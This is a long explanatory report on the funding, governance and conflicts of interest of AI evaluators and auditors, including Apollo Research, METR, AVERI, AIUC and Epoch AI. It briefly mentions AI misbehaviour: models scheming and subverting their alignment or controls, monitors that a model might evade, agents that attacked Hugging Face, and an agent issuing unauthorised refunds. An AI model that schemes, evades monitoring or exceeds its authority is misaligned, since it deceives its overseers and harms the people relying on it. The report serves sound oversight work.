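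The "pay but not select" rule that Brundage suggested could address both objections, since the developer would pay for the evaluation but could not choose a friendlier evaluator next time. METR would have to relax its ban on company money to take part. It would also still need a legal right to see the models and records. Without that right, a developer that had paid could still refuse individual requests, as Anthropic was free to do.

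## Apollo Research: from nonprofit project to company

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. It began in 2023 as a nonprofit project with a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives and manages a project's donations and takes legal responsibility for the project. Sponsorship lets a new group start work before it has its own charity. In January 2026 Apollo left its sponsor and became a public benefit corporation with outside investors.

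Apollo Research charged clients even when it was a nonprofit project, whereas METR refuses money from developers. Apollo's early work included designing deception tests under contract to what is now the UK's AI Security Institute and testing an OpenAI service before release. By November 2025, it generally asked clients to pay the market value of its work. Fees from the developers it evaluates therefore predate its becoming a company, which added shareholders and a product to sell.

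### Why Apollo converted

Apollo Research (2024) reported in December 2024 that it was still looking for philanthropists who would commit recurring seven-figure sums, and that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. Meanwhile, it had hired five people in six months and was adding Amazon and Microsoft to partners that already included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In announcing the conversion, Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was rising quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it by selling its own tools. Although a nonprofit can sell software, it can't fund the development by issuing shares.

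Apollo's product, Watcher, supervises coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), one part of Watcher blocks or redirects an agent in real time, and another lets a security team review past work to find failures. Apollo planned to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, including the developers whose models it evaluates.

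### Buying the research from the nonprofit

The new company needed the intellectual property that the nonprofit side had built up. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the parts it wanted, and the company bought them from the nonprofit at that price.

The price matters because nonprofits are banned from distributing their surplus. If a nonprofit sold its research cheaply to a company that its own managers partly owned, those managers would receive the surplus in another form. An outside valuation is the usual protection against this, but Apollo's announcement did not include the price or the valuer's name, so outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. Apollo's reputation and relationships with developers, which donors had helped pay for, were probably also worth a lot, but Apollo mentioned payment only for the intellectual property.

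To build its product, Apollo raised a seed round, a young company's first large sale of shares to outsiders. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund and the individuals Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. The investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take. None of them is a frontier developer, though some may own shares in one.

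Philanthropists still pay for part of Apollo's research and its policy work. This is awkward because the product team turns research that donors may have partly funded into software that belongs to the shareholders. Apollo intends to publish its monitoring research regularly, which would give the public some of the benefit.

In January, Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but it promised that the remaining funds would serve the nonprofit's mission, for instance by supporting other evaluators or research on scheming. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might convert, so its donors had some warning.

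### What the mission directors can block

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. The board had three seats in January, so it had room for only one mission director. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, took that seat.

Unlike ordinary PBC directors, mission directors have a mandate to put the mission first, so Kokotajlo could vote against a profitable contract without weighing the lost income. The mandate gives his vote no extra weight, so under simple majority voting he needs one of the other two directors to join him to block a proposal. On a six-seat board, two mission directors would need one ally to block a proposal with a 3–3 tie and two allies to pass one of their own.

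Apollo did not announce any power for mission directors to veto a sale of the company, a change of mission or a contract with a developer. It also did not explain who appoints them or can remove them. Stockholders normally elect a company's directors, so investors might be able to replace a mission director they disagree with unless the charter prevents it. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

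Even without a veto, a mission director can ask for information, argue against a decision and resign in public. A public resignation could seriously damage a firm that sells its judgement about safety, but it works best against a flagrant breach. It would be harder to resign over a gradual shift of staff from evaluations to a product.

### Evaluating developers and selling to them

By 2025 Apollo had evaluated models for all the major labs, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. Those labs can now buy both evaluations and Watcher from Apollo, which gives it two reasons to keep them satisfied, and its investors will notice if the labs don't buy. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it sold consulting to Enron while auditing the company.

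Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) predates the conversion by two months. Its main financial rules still help, but they fit a research group better than a company with a product.

| Apollo's rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No pay that depends on the outcome | A bonus for a favourable report | The hope of selling the developer more work, or Watcher |
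| No separate grants or investment from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | A developer buying a stake in its own evaluator | Product sales, and investors who also own shares in a developer |
| Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of its evaluation | Employees judging a company whose shares they own | Employees whose Apollo shares would gain value if the developer became a customer |

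Apollo could not resolve employees' financial interest in the company by extending its recusal rule, because excluding everyone with Apollo shares might leave nobody to do the evaluation. Apollo's published norms also set no limit on the share of its income that can come from developers, whereas FAR.AI caps this share at 10%.

Apollo's conflict of interest is greatest when it evaluates monitoring systems, because it sells one. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026), a post for Apollo, proposed that outside evaluators test whether developers' monitors would notice a model trying to evade them. A developer that failed the test would need a better monitor, so Apollo might gain from a harsh report as well as from a lenient one.

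Jotautaitė notes that AI developers build monitors from their own internal models, so they may never want to buy Watcher. But Apollo also hopes to sell it to businesses that use coding agents, and alarming findings about those agents could make them more likely to buy. This incentive doesn't make the findings wrong, and Apollo published evidence in 2024 that models can scheme, well before it had a monitoring product.

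### Six evaluators inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose earlier in development. Apollo wanted embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with the same access as its employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

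On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit Transluce and the company Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on it. The team is to assess four claims:

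- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The pilot is a much larger job than Apollo's usual work before a release. In September, Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of those days. For the first stage of the pilot, OpenAI promised access to selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring records, as well as conversations with researchers.

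OpenAI also provides the tools and computing power. It is unclear from press coverage of the pilot whether OpenAI also pays Apollo a fee, but under its own norms Apollo would ask for the market value of its work. For a young company, that could be a significant sum, since the work involves six people over four months.

OpenAI has some control over what Apollo publishes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. Apollo will write two public reports, one on training and the other on the remaining three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

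The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee who wanted to warn Apollo about a manager. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

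Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained to NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show what worried staff before anyone prepared an answer for an outsider.

Transluce is a useful comparison because it is a nonprofit in the same programme. It set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

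| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | PBC | Nonprofit |
| Length of pilot | Four months | Six weeks |
| Main question | Do models try to subvert control, and would OpenAI notice? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests work? |
| What OpenAI can ask it to remove | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit on publication | Information from employees needs confirmation | No results on internal-only models |
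| What it can disclose about the limits | How removals and refusals affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will give an unredacted report to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes there. But OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce did not get the access that Altman had promised, and says the access it has is "not comparable" to an employee's.

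### The dispute over access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision during talks. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to assess the four claims.

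If Meinke is right, Apollo could at best partly assess the first claim, about training. It would have little basis for judging what models had done during internal use, or whether OpenAI would have noticed. The talks had not ended by early December, so OpenAI could still widen the scope.

The complaint is some evidence against the fear that a commercial evaluator will keep quiet to please a customer. Apollo criticised OpenAI early and by name, even though it risked losing evaluation work and possibly software sales. But it had already accepted terms that, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it had earlier said fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Two months before the pilot, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary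 access and resources.

Investor pressure could explain why Apollo went ahead, but the nonprofits METR and Transluce joined the same programme with limits of their own. All three may have thought a weak pilot could lead to a better one. The reports will be a better test of Apollo's independence, especially if it finds something OpenAI would prefer to keep private.

### Luthien's quicker conversion

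Luthien, a small safety group that builds products for coding agents, also decided to become a PBC. It had joined a programme at Seldon Lab, a San Francisco startup accelerator. The programme ran from January to April 2026 and required a for-profit structure. Accelerators give young companies training and contacts, often in return for shares, which a nonprofit can't issue. Luthien also complained that grants arrived too slowly for a fast-moving market, and was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations to it would be tax-deductible.

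Luthien's founders had assigned their work directly to the new company, so it had no intellectual property to buy from the nonprofit. Luthien dealt with existing grants case by case. Its charter provides for a mission director chosen by a separate body, but Luthien postponed the appointment without setting a deadline.

For now, Luthien's founders are the main protection for its mission. Each of their shares carries seven votes, so if all other shares carried one vote, the founders would keep a majority as long as they together owned more than one-eighth of the shares. This protects the mission from investors who want to abandon it, but not from founders who change their minds. Apollo's single mission director has less power than Luthien's founders, but he is independent of the company.

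Luthien's case also shows how funders can influence a group's choice of legal form. A group that might have worked well as a charity has a strong reason to become a company if only companies can get the quickest support. Faster grants, or an accelerator that accepted nonprofits, would weaken that reason.

### For and against converting

Apollo's leaders can argue that the realistic alternative was a smaller Apollo that still charged developers and needed their permission to see anything. By May 2026 the company was hiring in London and San Francisco and preparing to open an office in Washington. Software sales could also make Apollo more independent, because it could earn income from ordinary businesses that buy Watcher, while a charity with a limit like FAR.AI's has to raise most of its other income from donors.

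METR's fundraising in 2026 weakens the claim that growth required investors, because it suggests that a leading evaluator could grow on donations. However, Apollo could not have counted on this in January, and few nonprofits are as well known as METR.

Investors also bring a risk that donors don't. They usually make their money when a company is sold or lists on a stock exchange, and the buyer could be an AI developer. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. A PBC's directors don't have to accept the highest offer, but Apollo's one mission director could not stop a sale that the other two directors supported.

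Apollo could reduce the conflict by refusing to sell Watcher to any developer it evaluates, and by letting its mission directors veto a sale of the company to one. Giving up those Watcher sales might cost Apollo little, since the developers already build their own monitors. The veto could cost more, because investors may pay less for shares in a company that has ruled out some of its richest potential buyers.

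## Two writers of audit standards: the nonprofit AVERI and the company AIUC

METR and Apollo examine AI systems, while the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American charity, works mainly on the rules for such examinations. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, co-founded it in 2025 and launched it in January 2026 with the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, describes its purpose as stopping AI companies from judging the safety of their own systems.

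The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) also writes an audit standard, but it has venture investors and arranges insurance for the products it certifies. Both organisations want outside audits to become normal, but they disagree about what an auditor should examine, and they get their money in very different ways. AIUC is one of AVERI's donors.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can accurately describe the model it tested but still give a wrong picture of the company. The auditors might test a well-behaved public chatbot while the developer runs a riskier version internally, or test a safe configuration that engineers change a week later. Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors" and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how many of them an audit can rule out.

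| Level | What the auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, mostly by querying it from outside, and some internal documents | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, partial access to the models' internals, staff interviews and records of decisions | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
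| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

A level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could find with great confidence that a developer's safeguards were poor.

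At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-4 is meant for situations like an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. The paper counts an early METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR had said in 2024 that it was not an auditor.

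Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

The attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, shows how much the choice of audit level matters. An AAL-1 audit of a model awaiting release would probably have missed the problem, because it covers one system and provides little information about how the company uses others internally. AAL-2 auditors look at company practices more broadly but might not have sampled that evaluation. Only an AAL-3 audit covers, by default, everything the company does.

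### Rules for auditors

The demands on auditors rise with the assurance level. At AAL-1, auditors need only make the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, they must also observe cooling-off periods, spread their income across clients and disclose the terms of the job. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay them.

The strictest payment rule starts at a level that Brundage and colleagues consider very difficult to reach today. Auditees could pay for all the audits they recommend for now. They know this is dangerous, and wanted progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. In August 2026, Brundage was still setting out options, including "pay but not select".

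The ban on directly owning the developer's shares covers only the lead auditor, and other team members may own some if they disclose it. A firm could exploit this by naming a lead auditor who owns no shares and leaving the actual auditing to a subcontractor who owns many. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. They leave some difficult cases for later, such as an auditor whose index fund holds shares in Google's parent company.

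These rules apply equally to nonprofit and for-profit auditors. The paper accepts for-profit auditors largely because it recommends that the private sector, not governments, do most of the auditing. Governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and a government that did all the auditing could use it against political opponents. The field also needs to grow quickly, and law firms, accounting firms and companies that test computer security already employ people with some of the right skills.

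This argument favors private auditors, whether nonprofits or companies, over public ones. It doesn't show that a company would report as honestly as a nonprofit. Contributors to the paper include people from Apollo, UL Solutions and AIUC, which all sell assessments, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage warns against auditors who churn out low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and "turn a profit".

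### AEF-1, a "bronze standard"

The levels are not detailed enough for an auditor to use directly. AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing to a working standard that the paper cites. AVERI staff helped to write it. Eight organisations, including AVERI, METR, Transluce and the research institute RAND, founded the forum in December 2025.

As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 deals with the terms on which an evaluator works:

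- The evaluator's pay may not depend on the result.
- The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- The evaluator chooses its own methods and decides what counts as success or failure.
- Readers should learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits applied to access and publication.

These rules would help readers judge how much freedom an evaluator had. They call for disclosures like METR's list of the subjects that OpenAI had put off limits. But an evaluator could follow all four rules and still run a weak test, and a developer could grant very little access as long as the report disclosed it.

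Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" that would settle practical questions, such as when a developer should give auditors access to its training records and whether auditors should read them on company laptops. AVERI can apply only "soft pressure" until a body with legal powers exists. The founding paper suggests that donors, insurers and others pay watchdogs to publish which assessments meet AEF-1.

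Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and they have little reason to adopt a rule that most of them would fail. AVERI has a milder version of the same problem. It sells nothing, so it earns nothing from an easy standard, but developers take part voluntarily, and a standard they ignore would have no effect. AVERI describes its recommended minimum, AAL-1, as the peak of current practice.

### A test that Google could not read

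AVERI runs pilots to show that difficult kinds of audit are possible, though it doesn't plan to become a regular auditor. Its best-known pilot, published on 27 August 2026, dealt with a problem that affects almost every test of a private model. An evaluator normally sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them and train the next model to answer them well. The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but developers almost never do this because the weights could be stolen.

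AVERI and Google got round this with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The software came from OpenMined, a nonprofit. The evaluation worked roughly as follows:

1. AVERI and Google each submitted code to run in the enclave, and nothing could run until both had approved it.
2. The hardware produced a signed record of the code it had loaded, so that each side could check that it was the approved version.
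3. Google's model and AVERI's questions entered the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The model answered the questions inside the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and it graded them itself.

The code was also a problem, because each side's programs contained trade secrets. OpenMined let a company black out parts of its code, but those parts could call only pre-approved functions with no network access. AVERI could then approve code it couldn't read, knowing that the hidden parts had no way to send its questions to Google.

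The pilot fell short of this design. According to MINT Lab, adapting the whole model was too big an engineering job, so some of Google's code was neither inspected nor restricted, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running. AVERI therefore had to trust Google to some extent that the enclave was sealed, although the system was designed to make trust unnecessary. Having an outside body verify the record would fix part of this.

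The pilot also used a model that was easy to host, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest in its family. It ran on a single chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the pilot's technical report names running on multiple chips as the next step. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's account of the work, calls the model "frontier class". AVERI's founding paper defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best, and by August 2026 Flash-Lite would hardly have qualified. Still, the pilot was a big advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used an obsolete public model and five rows of public data.

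AVERI's questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report on Gemini with written findings and a small number of measurements. The partners published only the method, without a safety score. They presented the pilot as a test of that method, and a score from so few measurements might have been misleading, so withholding one was reasonable for a first attempt. But the public learned only that Google couldn't see the questions, not how Gemini answered them. A developer that can keep the result private has much less reason to cheat on the test.

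Google did not pay AVERI, which according to Brundage "didn't take any compensation for this work". *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which is also an AVERI donor, with several years of support for OpenMined's software. Donors therefore bore part of the cost of testing a product for one of the world's richest companies. FAR.AI objects to free evaluations for the same reason, but the objection is weaker here because other evaluators can use the method.

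According to the technical report, running the enclave should add less than 5% to computing costs. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. If those costs fall, enclaves could make AI evaluations easier to re-check. With the developer's permission, a second team could put the same hidden questions to the same model, much as the technicians in Gujarat returned to the same chimney.

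### AIUC and its standard for AI agents

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that Nat Friedman's firm led the round and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann took part. Friedman had moved to Meta's AI laboratory by the time of the announcement. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been METR's chief operating officer.

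AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents that businesses use, such as one that answers customers' complaints. AIUC compares it to SOC 2, the security report that software companies show to cautious buyers. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the standard has 50 requirements and that AIUC also took Moody's ratings as a model. Moody's is a somewhat flawed model because bond issuers began to pay for their own ratings, which created a conflict of interest.

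AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, gives an example of how the AIUC-1 standard works. Suppose a company worries that its agent will issue refunds without permission. Under the standard, the company would restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the number or value of its transactions and keep a record of every action. It might also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The company, not the tester, would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

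AIUC focuses on AI agents, and AVERI focuses on the frontier models beneath them. AIUC argues that testing only the underlying model cannot show whether a particular agent is under control, because that depends heavily on the agent's tools, permissions and instructions. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business built on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. Both are right, and a bank that relied on only one of these audits could miss risks that the other was designed to find.

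They also put different weight on a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working through a problem. AVERI's paper proposes showing these notes to auditors even at AAL-1. AIUC warns that the notes may not match the steps the model actually took, and prefers records of an agent's actions. Those records are probably enough for an insurer settling a claim about a refund, but METR needed the agents' reasoning to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face.

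### Who writes, audits, buys and earns

AIUC issues the standard, and an AIUC employee leads work on it. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that more than 100 security executives from large companies gave advice and that Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase, UiPath and ElevenLabs gave technical input. Some of these companies mainly buy AI agents and would want a demanding standard, while others sell them and might want one they could pass. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, later received AIUC's first insurance policy for an AI agent.

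Accounts differ on who does AIUC's audits. InsurTech Analyst's *InsurTech startup AIUC launches with $15m seed funding* reported at the launch that AIUC tested systems itself, while AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki page, says that accredited third parties do the audits. Outside auditors would be an improvement, but they would still depend on AIUC for work if it chose which firms to accredit.

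The buyers of the AIUC-1 certificate are mostly companies that build or use AI agents and want to reassure others about them. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* suggests it for firms whose agents deal with customers, see confidential data or handle critical work. A software company hopes the certificate will help it win contracts, and the company's customers get some protection if the agent fails. AIUC earns money from the standard and its audits, and from insurance. Firms that arrange policies for other insurers usually take a commission on the premiums, and the insurers keep what is left after claims.

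On paper, AIUC writes the rules, helps with the testing and profits when a product passes. In accounting or product safety, this would look like a serious conflict of interest. AIUC argues that insurance instead gives it a reason to be honest.

### Would a careless insurer lose money?

Kvist told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". An insurer that certifies a faulty agent and insures it cheaply must pay when the agent leaks customers' data or invents a tax rule. It can also charge less for safer agents, as car insurers do for cars with airbags. The insurer learns of its mistakes from claims, without the surprise re-checks that were needed in Gujarat.

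AIUC can also learn from insurance claims which precautions work, by comparing the agents that caused losses with those that didn't, and change its standard accordingly. AVERI has no similar source of evidence. Brundage and colleagues add that premiums could give the public a continuously updated measure of AI risk if audits supplied insurers with reliable information.

However, the argument depends on who pays the claims, and AIUC's share of the losses matters more to its independence than anything in the standard. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back AIUC's policies. If they bear nearly all the losses while AIUC takes a commission on every sale, the insurers have a strong reason to want careful audits and AIUC has a weaker one. The insurers could strengthen AIUC's incentive by making it share the losses, or by dropping it after a year of heavy losses.

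An insurer can also profit from covering a dangerous product if the premium is high enough. A high premium still gives the seller a reason to make the product safer, but a rich company might simply pay it.

Rare disasters are a much bigger problem. Suppose an insurance policy pays up to $50 million a year, and an audit would halve the risk of either ordinary errors or a disaster.

| | Ordinary errors | Disaster |
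|---|---|---|
| How often | 10 times a year | Once in 1,000 years |
| Harm each time | $100,000 | $10 billion |
| Insurer pays each time | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Average yearly saving to the insurer from the audit | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Average yearly reduction in harm from the audit | $500,000 | $5 million |

An insurer saves the full value of the harm an audit prevents from ordinary errors, but only half a percent of that value for the disaster. An AAL-2 audit costing $1 million a year would prevent five times that amount in harm, yet an insurer considering only its own claims would not pay for it. A higher coverage limit would help, but no insurer can promise more than it and its backers can pay.

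Insurers also learn very little about disasters from claims. Losses from a bad standard for preventing data leaks will probably show up in their accounts within a few years, but a bad standard for preventing a once-in-1,000-years catastrophe could look profitable for someone's entire career.

Even ordinary losses could arrive all at once, because many agents run on the same few models. A single flaw might produce claims from hundreds of customers in a week. Because of this risk, AIUC urged the Financial Stability Board to have authorities track how many institutions depend on the same model or supplier. Insurers may respond by excluding AI from coverage altogether, and some have begun to. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the "fundamentally uncertain risks" of developing frontier models.

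The wish to grow also puts pressure on AIUC to keep its standard lenient. Kvist predicts a $500 billion market for agent insurance by 2030, and AIUC's investors presumably hope for a large share of it. A company collects premiums before it pays claims, so a lenient standard can bring quick growth before the resulting claims arrive. A competitor with an easier certificate would add to the pressure. However, insurers are used to this temptation, and those backing the policies can insist on seeing the losses before they let AIUC expand.

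Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers, so that a reckless company couldn't save money by going without it. Brundage and colleagues propose a limited version: governments that buy AI services would require frontier developers to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers would then scrutinize more companies, but this would do little about catastrophes unless the required coverage limit was very high. If no insurer would sell such a policy, the government would have to lower the limit, back the policy with its own money, or stop buying the services.

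Kvist cites historical precedents for AIUC, including Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and the crash tests that car insurers set up. These two fit AIUC poorly, because UL and the American insurers' crash-test body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, were separate nonprofits that didn't sell policies, while AIUC has put the tester and the seller in the same company.

### AVERI's donors

AVERI accepts no cash from frontier developers or their executives, but it accepts free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. At the launch, Brundage listed its financial supporters as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, the Good Forever Foundation, AIUC, Sympatico Ventures, and several current and former employees of frontier developers. None provides a majority of its funding.

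This policy is looser than METR's, which also bans donations from developers' current employees. An Anthropic engineer with valuable shares in the company could donate to AVERI but not to METR. The harm from such donations is probably small while AVERI writes about audits in general, but it would grow if AVERI did more evaluations like the one for Google.

The ban doesn't rule out AIUC's donation, because it covers the companies that auditors would examine, not those that sell audits or insurance. But AIUC has a lot to gain from AVERI's success. AVERI's founding paper recommends that governments clarify which insurance policies cover AI and require explicit coverage when they buy AI. It also cites AIUC's work as an example of how insurers could reward audited models. AIUC is also indirectly linked to a developer, since Anthropic's Ben Mann owns part of it.

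None of this shows that AIUC bought a favourable paper. Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend payment by insurers over the alternatives, and their doubts about insuring frontier development weaken the most ambitious claims for AIUC's business. Many people with no stake in AIUC also think insurers should encourage audits.

The donation will matter more if AVERI writes its gold standard and starts to judge who meets it, because it might then have to fail AIUC or the auditors AIUC works with. Brundage and colleagues want the future "auditor of auditors" to have strong representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, so that neither industry captures it. AVERI could apply the same reasoning to its own funding by extending its ban to companies that sell audits or insurance.

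## Public scoreboards: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a leaderboard ranks AI models by test results or users' votes. Either can become a public standard without a committee's approval. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, journalists repeat them, and buyers use them to choose between products. The Next Web (2026) reported that developers were consulting Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, before releases and product decisions.

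A high score is therefore worth money, and a developer can get one without building a better model. If it sees the questions early, it can train a model on them, or test the model on them every week and keep the changes that raise the score. If it can test many versions in private and publish only the best result, luck alone will push its score up.

FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena have both faced disputes over their scores, which measure capability, not safety. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark that the nonprofit Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI, and the dispute concerned early access to its questions. Chatbot Arena, which began as a university project and is now a company worth $3.1 billion, faced a dispute over selective reporting.

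### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI, which studies the progress of AI, collected mathematics problems for FrontierMath to test the limits of the best models. Many of the problems might take specialists hours or days to solve. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Nat Friedman, whose firm later led AIUC's first funding round, paid for a pilot. Epoch approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Its account does not give the contract's date or price, but before FrontierMath launched in November 2024, Epoch had already asked OpenAI for permission to name the company.

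OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore use the benchmark to measure its own progress during development, while its competitors could not.

The contract also let OpenAI decide when the public learned of its role. Epoch did not mention OpenAI at the launch. OpenAI gave permission shortly before 20 December, when it announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Epoch then named OpenAI as a supporter, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see the answers until January 2025, after people had complained online.

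The more than 60 mathematicians who had contributed signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email problems, so that the questions would stay secret. Many did not know that an AI company was paying for the work or that it would receive the answers. Epoch AI acknowledges that it could have told them more, because the contract allowed it to say that an AI company was the sponsor. Some contributors might have refused to help a developer measure and improve its models.

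There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. It said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and Epoch had a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. But outsiders could not check either statement, and a promise not to train on the problems does not rule out using them to choose between versions of a model.

Epoch's main technical remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems. A model that had memorised the other answers should do noticeably worse on these. Epoch was still finalising the set in January, so it could not yet have checked o3's December score this way.

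Fifty problems also allow only a rough check. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems, chance could easily move its score on 50 of them by 12 percentage points in either direction, which would hide a modest unfair advantage. OpenAI was also still to receive the problems themselves, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them. AVERI's later pilot with Google avoided this weakness by hiding the questions from the developer too.

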